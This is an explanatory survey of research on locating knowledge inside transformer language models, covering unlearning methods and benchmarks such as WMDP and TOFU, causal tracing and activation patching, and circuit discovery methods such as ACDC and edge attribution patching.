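# Locating knowledge in language models, and separating what should be forgotten from what should be kept

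## What does it mean to locate knowledge in a language model?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. Its knowledge of virology, a novelist or a stranger's phone number depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Localisation is the attempt to find which weights, or larger parts of the network, are responsible for a given piece of knowledge or capability. Researchers study it partly out of scientific interest and partly because developers sometimes need to correct a fact, delete private data or remove a hazardous capability after training, and retraining without the offending text is usually too expensive.

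*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) shows the main obstacle in biology, which is that removing hazardous knowledge can also remove harmless knowledge. The team used a method called CUT to fine-tune Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion weights, to lose hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity. Accuracy on their multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, where blind guessing scores 25%. Accuracy on MMLU, a general test across 57 subjects, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Within MMLU, the model kept its accuracy on college biology but not on virology, because it had lost introductory virology along with the hazardous kind.

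Part of the explanation is that Li and colleagues used ordinary Wikipedia text as the material to protect, so the training did little to preserve introductory virology. The other likely part is that hazardous and benign knowledge share parts of the network. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of vaccine modelling, which relies on much the same mechanics as making a virus more transmissible, so an update aimed at one changes weight matrices used for both. *CRISP* (2025), which sorts the internal features of two models into groups, found that the features common to hazardous and benign biology mostly track formatting, document structure and neutral technical vocabulary. Damage to those features would affect abilities well beyond virology. A conflict component is a part of the network that must change for forgetting to succeed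 but must stay the same for other abilities to survive.

### The network as a graph of components

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and most localisation research describes them using the terms from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The model first turns each token into a vector, called its embedding. The vector then passes through a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP (a multilayer perceptron, also called a feed-forward layer). Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. The running total at each token position, which is the original embedding plus the output of every layer so far, is called the residual stream. After the last block, a final matrix converts this total into a score for every possible next token.

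An attention layer consists of several attention heads working in parallel, and their job is to move information between positions. The output of one head at position $i$ is

$$h(x)_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_V\, x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$. The attention pattern $A$ sets how much the head takes from each position, while the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what it takes and how that arrives. An MLP block, by contrast, works on each position separately.

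Since everything adds into the same stream, any component can respond to the output of any earlier one, even across many layers. Elhage and colleagues describe these connections precisely with "virtual weights", the product of the matrix that one layer uses to add to the stream and the matrix that a later layer uses to take from it. The network can then be treated as a graph, with components as nodes and these connections as edges. A component is whatever part the researcher treats as one unit, usually a head or an MLP block but sometimes a single weight matrix or something smaller. Even toy models have large graphs. The models trained for *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) have 16 layers with 32 heads each, which gives 528 heads and MLP blocks and more than 130,000 connections between them. A circuit is a small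 subgraph that is causally responsible for some behaviour.

The same framework suggests why components might have more than one use. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as there are dimensions to carry their results, so signals have to overlap. Elhage and colleagues used examples from models with at most two layers and no MLPs, so their findings about particular heads may not hold in large models, although the algebra does.

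### MLP blocks as key-value memories

MLP blocks hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's weights, and they are where most researchers look for facts. The reason is a way of reading their arithmetic that Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed. Leaving out bias terms, an MLP block computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = f(xK^{\top})\,V = \sum_{i=1}^{d_m} m_i\, v_i, \qquad m_i = f(x \cdot k_i)$$

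Here $x$ is the input vector, $f$ is a simple non-linear function (one common choice sets negative numbers to zero), $k_i$ is the $i$-th row of the first weight matrix and $v_i$ is the $i$-th row of the second. Each $k_i$ acts as a key, and the better the input matches it, the larger the coefficient $m_i$. Each $v_i$ is a value, and the block adds the sum of these value vectors, weighted by their coefficients, to the residual stream. If a fact is stored in one particular place, a value vector is therefore a natural candidate.

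The formula is undisputed algebra, but calling the rows memories is an interpretation, as *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) acknowledges, and it needs evidence. Geva and colleagues took a 16-layer model with 4,096 keys per layer, sampled 160 keys, and had graduate students read the 25 training snippets that activated each key most strongly. The students found at least one recognisable pattern for every key. One key in the sixth layer responded to military text ending in "base" or "bases", and one in the last layer responded to text about television shows. To test the values, the researchers converted each value vector into a ranking of next tokens and checked whether the top-ranked token matched the one that actually followed the key's best snippet. The two matched up to 3.5% of the time in the upper layers. Chance would give 0.0004%,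 so the effect is real, but matches are far too rare to suggest that each row stores one fact.

In the same experiments, the students found an average of 3.6 patterns per key. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the memories in a layer, and in at least about 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual memory. These results suggest that recall is a sum over hundreds of rows, each of which contributes to many different sums, rather than a lookup in a single row. Later work still often treats value vectors as the storage site. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) do so explicitly in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, and they list the neglect of attention layers as a limitation.

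### Editing and unlearning

Model editing replaces a specific piece of knowledge with a chosen alternative, for instance by making a model place a landmark in a different city. CounterFact, a common dataset for editing, contains 21,919 records, each pairing a true fact with a false one for the model to adopt. Unlearning removes knowledge without necessarily replacing it. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes the ideal result as a model that behaves as if it had never trained on the unwanted data. Producing that reference model is usually too expensive when the model is large, so researchers approximate the goal with a forget set, examples of what the model should lose, and a retain set, examples on which its behaviour should stay the same. Losing abilities that the model should have kept is called collateral damage.

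Most methods then fine-tune the weights $\theta$ to minimise a sum of two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

The forget loss falls as the model gets worse on the forget set, and the retain loss is low when the model still does well on the retain set. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the retain loss relative to the forget loss, though some papers put it on the forget loss instead. The retain loss is usually either the ordinary training loss or a penalty for drifting from the original model. The forget loss varies more, but three versions are common.

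Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by raising the prediction loss on the forget set instead of lowering it. That loss has no upper bound, so the optimiser can keep damaging the model long after the target knowledge is gone. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) saw models begin to produce gibberish after two passes over the forget set.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) addresses that collapse. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) adapts a technique that trains models on pairs of better and worse answers, but uses only the worse answer, which is the one to forget. Let $r$ be the answer's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the original. The loss given in *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) then simplifies to $\frac{2}{\beta}\log(1 + r^{\beta})$, where $\beta$ is a positive constant. This loss cannot fall below zero, and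 its gradient fades as $r$ shrinks, so training changes the model less once the answer has become much less likely.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on a model's internal activations, the vectors it computes on the way to its output, rather than on its answers. At one chosen layer, RMU pushes the activations for forget-set text towards a fixed random vector and keeps those for retain-set text close to their original values. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) writes the random vector as $c\,\mathbf{u}$, a constant times a random direction. CUT, the method in the virology case, also pushes forget-set activations and preserves retain-set ones, but it pushes along a direction computed by taking the model's activations for "You are a novice at [topic]" and subtracting those for "You are an expert at [topic]".

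With any of these losses, an experimenter can let the optimiser change every weight or only those in components picked out by a localisation method. Qiu and colleagues treat this choice as independent of the choice of loss. Experimenters restrict the optimiser in the hope that weights left unchanged cannot cause collateral damage.

### Three claims about location

That hope conflates three claims about a component: that it affects the output, that it stores the knowledge, and that changing it is the best way to remove the knowledge.

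Effect on the output is the easiest to test. A researcher can ablate the component, setting its output to zero or to an average value, and see whether the answer changes. Or she can use activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run of the model with the activation from another run. (Causal tracing, the best-known method for facts, is a form of patching.) Suppose that ablating an attention head stops the model from completing "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris". The head matters for the answer, but it may contain nothing about Paris. Perhaps an MLP block several layers earlier supplied the fact and the head only moved it to the end of the prompt, in which case the same head probably moves many other facts too.

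Saying that a fact is stored in certain weights means that training changed those weights to encode it. In an ordinary model nobody knows which weights those are, because training updates all the weights at once. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) explains why it is circular to treat the output of an attribution method (a method that scores weights or neurons by their apparent contribution) as the true location. If a localisation method matches the attribution scores, that shows only that the two agree, and both could be wrong. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing the location before training. Lee and colleagues train a model on the forget set while allowing only a chosen 10% of value vectors to change, and *LACUNA* does something similar with individual weights, using the personal details of invented people. An unlearning method has oracle localisation when it is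 given the exact location of the weights that encode the target knowledge.

Even if we knew exactly where a model stores a piece of knowledge, we still wouldn't know the best place to intervene, because that depends on the loss, how long the optimiser runs, and what else uses the same weights. If a value vector holds both the target and something worth keeping, it could be a poor place to make the change. There may also be easier ways to stop the model from giving an answer. Lee and colleagues cite evidence that existing unlearning methods mostly alter how the model retrieves knowledge and leave the value vectors largely alone. RMU's developers chose which layers to update by searching for the settings that worked best. Their result is evidence about where RMU works, but not that those layers store knowledge of hazardous biology.

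Arguments for localised unlearning often go from the first claim to the third and assume the one in between, about storage. Each step needs its own experiment, and the oracle experiments so far have had mixed results.

### Location is not separation

Localisation, which concerns where knowledge is stored, is distinct from entanglement, which Wybitul and colleagues define as the degree to which two bodies of knowledge share structure in the network, whether representations, pathways or weights. Neither determines the other. Virology could be confined to two MLP blocks and still be heavily entangled with immunology in those blocks. It could also be spread across every layer yet remain separable, if it occupied directions in the residual stream that nothing else used.

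"Entangled" is also used more loosely, to describe overlap in the data. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) calls a setting highly entangled when the retain set comes from the same field as the forget set, and reports that 20.8% of single words overlap between the two sets for biology and 27.5% for cybersecurity. Such overlap makes unlearning likely to damage knowledge that should be kept. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) finds that the retained examples most strongly correlated with the forget set are the most vulnerable. Maini and colleagues saw the same ordering when they made a model forget ten invented authors: performance dropped sharply on other invented authors, less on real ones and hardly at all on general facts. But a model can process two texts quite differently even when they share vocabulary, and only measurements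 inside the model can show whether it does.

### How researchers judge success

The basic measurements are accuracy on the forget set, which should fall, and accuracy on the retain set, which should not. Researchers also use general benchmarks such as MMLU to check for wider damage. Forgetting and retention have to be measured together because a model that outputs nonsense gets a perfect score on forgetting.

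Unlearning research relies mainly on two datasets. TOFU, from Maini and colleagues, contains 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictitious authors. Because the authors are invented, researchers can teach a model these facts and know that it has no other source for them. WMDP, from Li and colleagues, contains 3,668 multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry.

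The form of the question changes the result. Fine-tuning can suppress one wording of an answer and leave others intact, so evaluators also ask paraphrased questions. Multiple-choice questions are useful because the model can't give a vague answer, though guessing among four options is right a quarter of the time. TOFU looks at the probabilities the model assigns to answers, as well as the text it generates. For each question it computes a truth ratio, the average probability of several wrong answers divided by the probability of a paraphrased right one, with both adjusted for length. It then uses a statistical test to compare the distribution of these ratios with that of a model never trained on the forget set. This catches a model that no longer generates the right answer but still assigns it a higher probability than the wrong ones.

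A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activations to see whether the answer to a question can be recovered from them. Li and colleagues trained linear probes on half of their biology and cybersecurity questions and tested them on the other half. On models treated with CUT, the probes did only slightly better than chance. A linear probe can miss information that the network encodes in a more complicated way, so a probe's failure is encouraging but not conclusive.

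The harshest common check on unlearning is the relearning test, in which researchers train the unlearned model a little more on related data and see whether the lost knowledge returns. Training on the forgotten facts would teach them again, so Boglioni and colleagues train on the personal details of other invented people. They then prompt the model 200 times and count how many of the 100 forgotten profiles leak at least once. If a forgotten email address comes back, it can't have come from the new data, so barring a lucky guess, it was still in the weights and the unlearning had only hidden it.

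## How does causal tracing find where a fact is recalled?

Causal tracing starts with a fact that a model gets right. Researchers scramble the part of the prompt that names the subject, so that the model usually gets the fact wrong, and then restore one internal state at a time to see which ones bring back the right answer. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method, and much of the later research on factual recall either builds on its results or disputes them.

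### Three runs of one prompt

The researchers run the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle". In the clean run, they leave the prompt alone and save the residual stream at every layer and token position. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, making it hard for the model to tell which landmark the prompt is about. In the third run, they add the noise again but overwrite the residual stream at one layer and token position with the vector saved there in the clean run. The model then computes everything after that point as usual.

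Let $\mathbb{P}[o]$ be the probability of the correct answer $o$ in the clean run and $\mathbb{P}_*[o]$ its probability in the corrupted run. If the third run restores the vector $h_i^{(l)}$, at layer $l$ and position $i$, the total effect (TE) and the indirect effect (IE) are

$$\mathrm{TE} = \mathbb{P}[o] - \mathbb{P}_*[o], \qquad \mathrm{IE} = \mathbb{P}_{*,\,\text{clean } h_i^{(l)}}[o] - \mathbb{P}_*[o]$$

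The total effect is the damage done by the noise, and the indirect effect is how much of that damage one restored vector undoes.

As an invented example, suppose the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 60% in the clean run and 10% in the corrupted run, a total effect of 50 percentage points. Restoring the layer-15 vector at the last token of "Space Needle" raises the probability to 35%, so that vector has an indirect effect of 25 points, half the total. Restoring the vector for "downtown" at the same layer raises it to 12%, an indirect effect of 2 points. Tracing a single fact through a 48-layer model with an eight-token prompt takes 384 restorations. Averaging the results over many facts produces a map of where restoration helps.

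### An early site and a late site

Meng and colleagues made this map for GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion weights, using 1,000 facts that the model already completed correctly. The noise cut the average probability of the correct token from 27.0% to 8.5%, a total effect of roughly 18.6 percentage points.

Restoration helped most at the last token of the prompt, in the upper layers, and at the last token of the subject, in the middle layers. The late site is unsurprising, since the model reads its prediction from that position and has nearly finished computing it. Restoring a single vector at the subject's last token in layer 15, long before the model had to produce an answer, recovered 8.7 points on average, almost half of the total effect.

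The researchers next restored MLP and attention outputs separately to tell their effects apart. Restoring a single layer had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the early site, restoring ten MLP layers recovered up to 6.6 percentage points, while restoring ten attention layers recovered only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the late site, where restoring the best group of ten attention layers raised the probability to 16.5%.

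A further experiment restored residual-stream vectors while holding the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Vectors from the lowest layers then lost their effect, whereas vectors from higher layers kept most of it. Holding the attention outputs fixed produced no such change. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers take in a representation of the subject and output what the model has memorised about it, after which attention carries the result to the end of the prompt. (They also tested this by rewriting one MLP matrix to change a fact.)

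The best location varies from prompt to prompt. When the window of MLP blocks was chosen separately for each prompt, the probability rose to 23.6% on average, close to the clean value. The best fixed location across all prompts raised it to only 15.0%. Some facts don't depend on the last subject token. In GPT-2 XL, the maker of "Windows Media Player" is identified from the word "Windows", and the word "Electric" hardly matters for the headquarters of "Mitsubishi Electric". The average map is therefore only a first guess at where a particular fact is recalled.

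### How the settings change the map

Other forms of activation patching can give different maps of the same model. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, repeated the GPT-2 XL experiment on 145 pairs of prompts. They compared adding noise to the subject with replacing it with a similar one, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". The peak in the MLP effects was two to five times higher with noise than with replacement, and the bump around layer 16 barely stood out when the subject was replaced.

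Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model in a state that did not occur in training, which disrupts more than its access to the fact. The best evidence comes from another task, in which GPT-2 small has to complete "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Certain attention heads copy the right name, and on clean prompts they give it 0.58 of their attention on average. After a replacement, they behave the same way with the names switched. After noise, they split their attention between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21. Restoring the heads that normally steer their attention recovers all of the lost performance after a replacement, but only about half of it after noise. Zhang and Nanda do not go as far as calling the noise results illusory. On some arithmetic tasks, replacement gives a sharper peak than noise does.

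Meng and colleagues set the standard deviation of the noise at three times that of the token embeddings, and found that much weaker noise did too little damage for tracing to work. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends paired prompts instead of noise. *PatchLens* (2026) also uses a pair, the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, in its description of research practice.

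The choice of paired prompts determines which components patching can find. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds components that deal with the landmark, and patching from an Italian translation finds those that track the language. Changing "in the city of" to "in the country of" finds those that select which attribute to recall. Patching misses components that do the same thing for both prompts. With "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", for example, it misses whatever makes the model answer with a country, even though the answer depends on it.

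Restoring a window of layers at once also makes the results harder to interpret. Zhang and Nanda compared restoring several MLP blocks together with restoring each one alone and adding up the effects. In the original noise setting, the peak from joint restoration was 1.40 times as high as that from the summed effects for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. The layers may do something together that none does alone, or restoring them all may stop corrupted information from re-entering between them. In either case, the 6.6 points at the early site are an effect of the whole window and can't be credited to its central layer.

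Meng and colleagues measured effects by probability, but Zhang and Nanda prefer the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the right answer minus its score for a chosen wrong one. Raw scores are closer to what components add to the residual stream. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a component adding 2 to a token's score might raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

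The choice bears directly on the claim about the last subject token. Zhang and Nanda divided the total MLP effect at that token by the total at the tokens in the middle of the subject:

| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

When effects are measured by logit difference, the last token's lead nearly disappears with replacement, and the middle tokens have the larger effect with noise. Another weakness of probability is that it can't fall below zero, so if the corruption has already made the right answer very unlikely, probability won't reveal a component that works against that answer. Logit difference can also give false positives. A corrupted model usually scores the wrong answer higher than the right one, so a patch that simply damages the model can lower the wrong answer's score and look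 like a recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda advise using several measures and checking the individual scores.

### Restoring and corrupting test different things

Causal tracing puts clean activations into a corrupted run, but a researcher can also put corrupted activations into a clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that putting in clean activations tests whether they are sufficient to restore the answer, while corrupting them tests whether they are necessary to keep it.

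Suppose component C produces the answer only when A and B both work. Restoring A or B alone has no effect because the other is still corrupted, so a search by restoring finds only C. Corrupting any of the three breaks the answer. If either A or B is enough, restoring finds all three, but corrupting A has no effect because B still works. Real models have this second structure in backup heads, which take over when researchers disable the head that usually does the task. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup compensated for about 70% of the original component's contribution, so ablation revealed only 30% of it.

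A residual-stream vector at layer 15 includes the contributions of the layers below it, so restoring the vector restores those contributions too. A large indirect effect at layer 15 therefore shows that the information is present by that layer, but not that layer 15 supplied it. This is why the argument about storage relies mainly on the separate MLP experiments.

### How the model gets from subject to answer

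Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied what happens between the early and late sites in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, using about 1,200 facts each for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, a model with six billion weights. They first blocked the last position from attending to other parts of the prompt over a window of several layers. Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the words that express the relation reduced it by 35% to 45%, with the largest reductions in earlier layers. The last position therefore seems to receive information about the relation first and about the subject later.

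To see what the subject's vector contained by that stage, the team used the model's final output matrix to convert it into a ranking of tokens. At layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, the top tokens for "Iron Man" included "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark". The team then measured what share of the top 50 tokens appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject, leaving out common words. At the last subject token, this share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. Cancelling the updates from ten early MLP blocks reduced the share by about 88%, while cancelling attention updates reduced it by less than 30%.

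The early MLP blocks add many attributes to the subject's vector at once, largely because the model reads from left to right. In "Beats Music is owned by", the position of "Music" can't receive information from later words, so its vector can't depend on whether the prompt goes on to ask about the owner or the founding date.

The model selects the right attribute mainly through attention in its upper layers. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 XL prompts, at least one attention layer's update to the last position had the final answer as its top token, compared with 31.3% for MLP updates. Blocking attention to the subject reduced the 68.2% to 30.2%. The answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector, so the attention heads did more than pass along that vector's top token.

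Some heads also seem to store facts. In 30.2% of the GPT-2 XL cases where attention extracted the answer, and 39.3% of the GPT-J cases, the weights of some head mapped a subject token directly to the answer. These mappings were spread over 150 heads in GPT-2 XL. Geva and colleagues acknowledge that reading vectors and weights through the output matrix is only approximate, but if they are right, an edit restricted to MLP blocks could leave part of a fact in the attention heads. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) find several independent mechanisms whose contributions add up in favour of the correct attribute, so disabling one may only weaken the answer.

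### Can researchers find the fact in individual neurons?

In the key-value reading of an MLP block, each neuron corresponds to one key and one value. Before causal tracing, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, tried to identify the few neurons that express a given fact. They selected neurons by using gradients to estimate how much each one contributed to the answer in fill-in-the-blank prompts. Suppressing these neurons weakened the model's expression of the fact, and amplifying them strengthened it. The neurons also tended to activate on ordinary text that expressed the same fact.

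None of this shows that the neurons store the fact, and the method also transferred poorly to GPT-2 XL. When Meng and colleagues applied it to that model, it narrowed each fact down to about ten neurons or fewer. After they edited those neurons, the model gave the new, false answer a higher probability than the true one in 28.7% of cases, up from 22.2% before any edit. They used default settings from another group's implementation, so tuning might have improved the result somewhat.

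*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) disputes the broader idea that MLP weights store facts like a key-value store. It shows that the same editing methods can also change how a model handles certain grammatical patterns, so a successful edit can't establish that a neuron is specific to a fact. The paper argues that MLP weights hold patterns that fall short of knowledge, though this objection is partly about what counts as knowledge.

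Work on knowledge neurons continues all the same. *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) extends the approach to models that process images. In one of its comparisons, suppressing the neurons picked by an earlier method did the least harm to other knowledge but also had less effect on the target knowledge, so low collateral damage may simply mean that the chosen neurons have little effect.

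Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to work out the full computation in *Fact Finding*, a series of posts from 2023. The task was to recall whether an athlete played baseball, basketball or American football. In Pythia 2.8B, an open model, the team reduced recall for athletes with two-token names to five consecutive MLP blocks, which got 86% right on a filtered set of names. The input to these blocks is essentially a first-name vector plus a surname vector. That makes the task harder than it looks. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both played basketball, but a linear function $f$ of the sum would satisfy

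$$f(\text{Michael Jordan}) + f(\text{Tim Duncan}) = f(\text{Michael Duncan}) + f(\text{Tim Jordan})$$

and would have to give a high basketball score to at least one of two people who may not exist. The blocks need something closer to a logical AND.

The simplest possibility was that individual neurons each recognise a full name and output everything the model knows about that person. To test it, the team measured how far a neuron's activation $E$ departs from simple addition, where $A$ means that the first name matches and $B$ that the surname does:

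$$E(A \wedge B) - E(\neg A \wedge B) - E(A \wedge \neg B) + E(\neg A \wedge \neg B)$$

This measure equals 1 for a neuron that computes a perfect AND and 0 for one that only adds its inputs. Among neurons with a direct effect on the answer, the median neuron produced only about 23% of its AND-like behaviour itself, and the rest came from earlier blocks. Neurons' effects on one fact about Michael Jordan were also almost uncorrelated with their effects on other facts about him. Both results are evidence against the one-step account.

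A second hypothesis was that the first few blocks scramble each name into a distinctive code and later blocks look up the facts. If this were strictly true, a probe couldn't predict the sport better than chance until the lookup began, but probe accuracy rose fairly smoothly from block to block. The team kept a looser version of the hypothesis, mainly because they couldn't find a way to rule it out.

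They did find one neuron, in layer 5, that responded strongly to baseball players. Given a baseball player and another athlete, it activated more strongly on the baseball player about 89% of the time, and fixing it at its average value raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. But it responded to many players, and also to the word "External" in Wikipedia's "External Links", so deleting it would be a poor way to remove one athlete's sport. The team judged that it had "mostly failed" at the ambitious version of its goal. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, still describe the mechanisms of fact storage as unclear, and they instead construct MLPs that contain chosen facts.

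### Do newer models recall facts the same way?

Most of this evidence comes from GPT-style models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) applied causal tracing to 17 models from several families, with 100 correctly recalled facts per experiment. GPT and LLaMA models showed the usual early MLP site. In Qwen models, and in a DeepSeek model distilled into Qwen, restoring early attention layers at the last subject token had a larger effect than restoring MLP blocks.

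Choe and colleagues' experiments did not all agree. When they restored a clean state but kept the early attention outputs corrupted, recovery in the Qwen models fell only slightly. They think this test failed to suppress attention properly, and when they set attention outputs to zero over five layers at a time, early attention did appear to matter. Redundancy is another possible explanation, since an attention layer could be sufficient for recall but not necessary if another component can back it up. The DeepSeek model is built on Qwen, so it adds little independent evidence. But Meng and colleagues had already noticed more early attention at the subject in GPT-J and the 20-billion-weight GPT-NeoX than in GPT-2 XL.

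*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) supports the original account in a different kind of model. Masked diffusion models fill in hidden tokens and can use context from both sides, so processing at the subject's position can use the question. Tracing still found an early MLP site at the last subject token and a late attention site at the answer in all four models tested, two of which were diffusion models. Disabling MLP blocks and a gradient-based analysis pointed to the same early site. The two-stage pattern evidently doesn't depend on reading from left to right, although the Qwen results suggest that the component contributing most to the early stage can vary.

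None of these replications establishes which weights hold the fact. *Weight Patching* (2026) looks for such weights by comparing a base model with a specialised version of it. Separately, it uses activation patching to find where information takes effect while the model runs.

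## How is a whole circuit found?

Circuit discovery searches for the smallest set of components and connections that can do a task without the rest of the network. Causal tracing, by contrast, measures how much each internal state matters for an answer but doesn't show which connections carry information between components.

### The search problem

A search starts from clean prompts on which the model shows some behaviour, each paired with a corrupted prompt that has similar wording but a different answer. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, for instance, pair "Tirana, the capital of" with the same phrase about Brasilia. To run a candidate circuit, researchers give the model the clean prompt, but on every connection outside the circuit they substitute the activation from the corrupted prompt. Component $v$ then receives

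$$\sum_{e=(u,v)} \left( i_e\, z_u + (1-i_e)\, z'_u \right)$$

where the sum runs over the connections, or edges, into $v$ from earlier components $u$. The number $i_e$ is 1 if the edge is in the circuit and 0 if it isn't, $z_u$ is the output of $u$ in the current run, and $z'_u$ is its output on the corrupted prompt. If every edge is in the circuit, this is just the full model on the clean prompt.

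Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, write the search for a circuit $C$ in the full graph $G$ as

$$\arg\min_{C \subset G}\; \mathbb{E}\big[D\big(p_G(y \mid x)\,\|\,p_C(y \mid x, \tilde{x})\big)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad 1 - \frac{|C|}{|G|} \geq s$$

Here $x$ is a clean prompt, $\tilde{x}$ is its corrupted version, and $s$ is the share of edges that the circuit must leave out. $D$ measures how far the circuit's predictions are from the full model's. It is often the KL divergence, which is zero only when two probability distributions are identical. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges and therefore $2^{32{,}491}$ possible circuits, so every practical method approximates the search instead of checking them all.

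### A circuit found by hand

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out the best-known circuit without using an automatic search. In their task, indirect object identification, GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The model gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the average logit difference is 3.56.

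The team worked backwards from the model's output using path patching. Path patching replaces a head's output with its output on a sentence containing three unrelated names, but only along the direct routes to a chosen destination. This measures how much one head influences another without counting effects that pass through other heads.

The team patched the routes to the final prediction and found three heads in the upper layers that attend to a name and copy it. When the team simulated each head attending fully to a name, that name was among the head's top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The team then looked for what influences these "name movers" and found four heads in the middle layers that keep them from attending to "John". Those four depend on earlier heads that detect that "John" has appeared twice. Together, the heads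 find the names, discard the repeated one and output the other.

Wang and colleagues also found a couple of heads that work against the right answer, and speculate that these might limit the model's losses when it is wrong. When the team disabled all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads compensated. They added the eight strongest of these backup heads to the circuit, which has 26 heads.

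Those 26 heads can't do the task alone. Wang and colleagues left every MLP block running throughout. Removing any single block after the first did little harm, but removing all of them together made the model fail at the task. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to apply the method to facts, given the evidence that MLP blocks help recall them.

Wang and colleagues used the circuit to predict a weakness in the model. If the model picks the name that isn't repeated, then repeating "Mary" in an extra sentence should confuse it. With that sentence added, the model scored the wrong name higher 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated "John" instead. They concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

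### Removing one edge at a time

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the patching with an algorithm called ACDC. It begins with the full graph and visits the components in order from the output back to the input. At each one, it tries removing every incoming edge in turn, by putting the corrupted activation on that edge. If $H$ is the graph at that point and $H'$ the graph without the edge, ACDC deletes the edge for good when

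$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H') - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

and otherwise keeps it. A higher threshold $\tau$ produces a smaller circuit.

In one test, GPT-2 small had to complete sentences like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. It did worse on the indirect object task, where it found the heads that lower the correct answer's score only when the threshold was very low.

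ACDC needs a separate forward pass for every edge it tests, so the compute required rises steeply with model size. It is also greedy, meaning that it never retests a deleted edge, even if later deletions would have made it important. In one of Conmy and colleagues' experiments, the order in which ACDC tested the edges changed the result.

### Estimating every edge at once

Attribution patching replaces all those separate experiments with an estimate based on gradients. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied it to edges, a method known as edge attribution patching (EAP). Let $L$ be a loss that rises as the model gets worse at the task. The estimated effect of corrupting the edge from $u$ to $v$ is

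$$(z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\, \nabla_v L$$

The first factor is the change in the activation, and the second is the rate at which the loss changes with the input to $v$. One forward pass on the clean prompt, one on the corrupted prompt and one backward pass give both factors for every edge in the network. The researcher then ranks the edges by the size of their scores and keeps the top ones.

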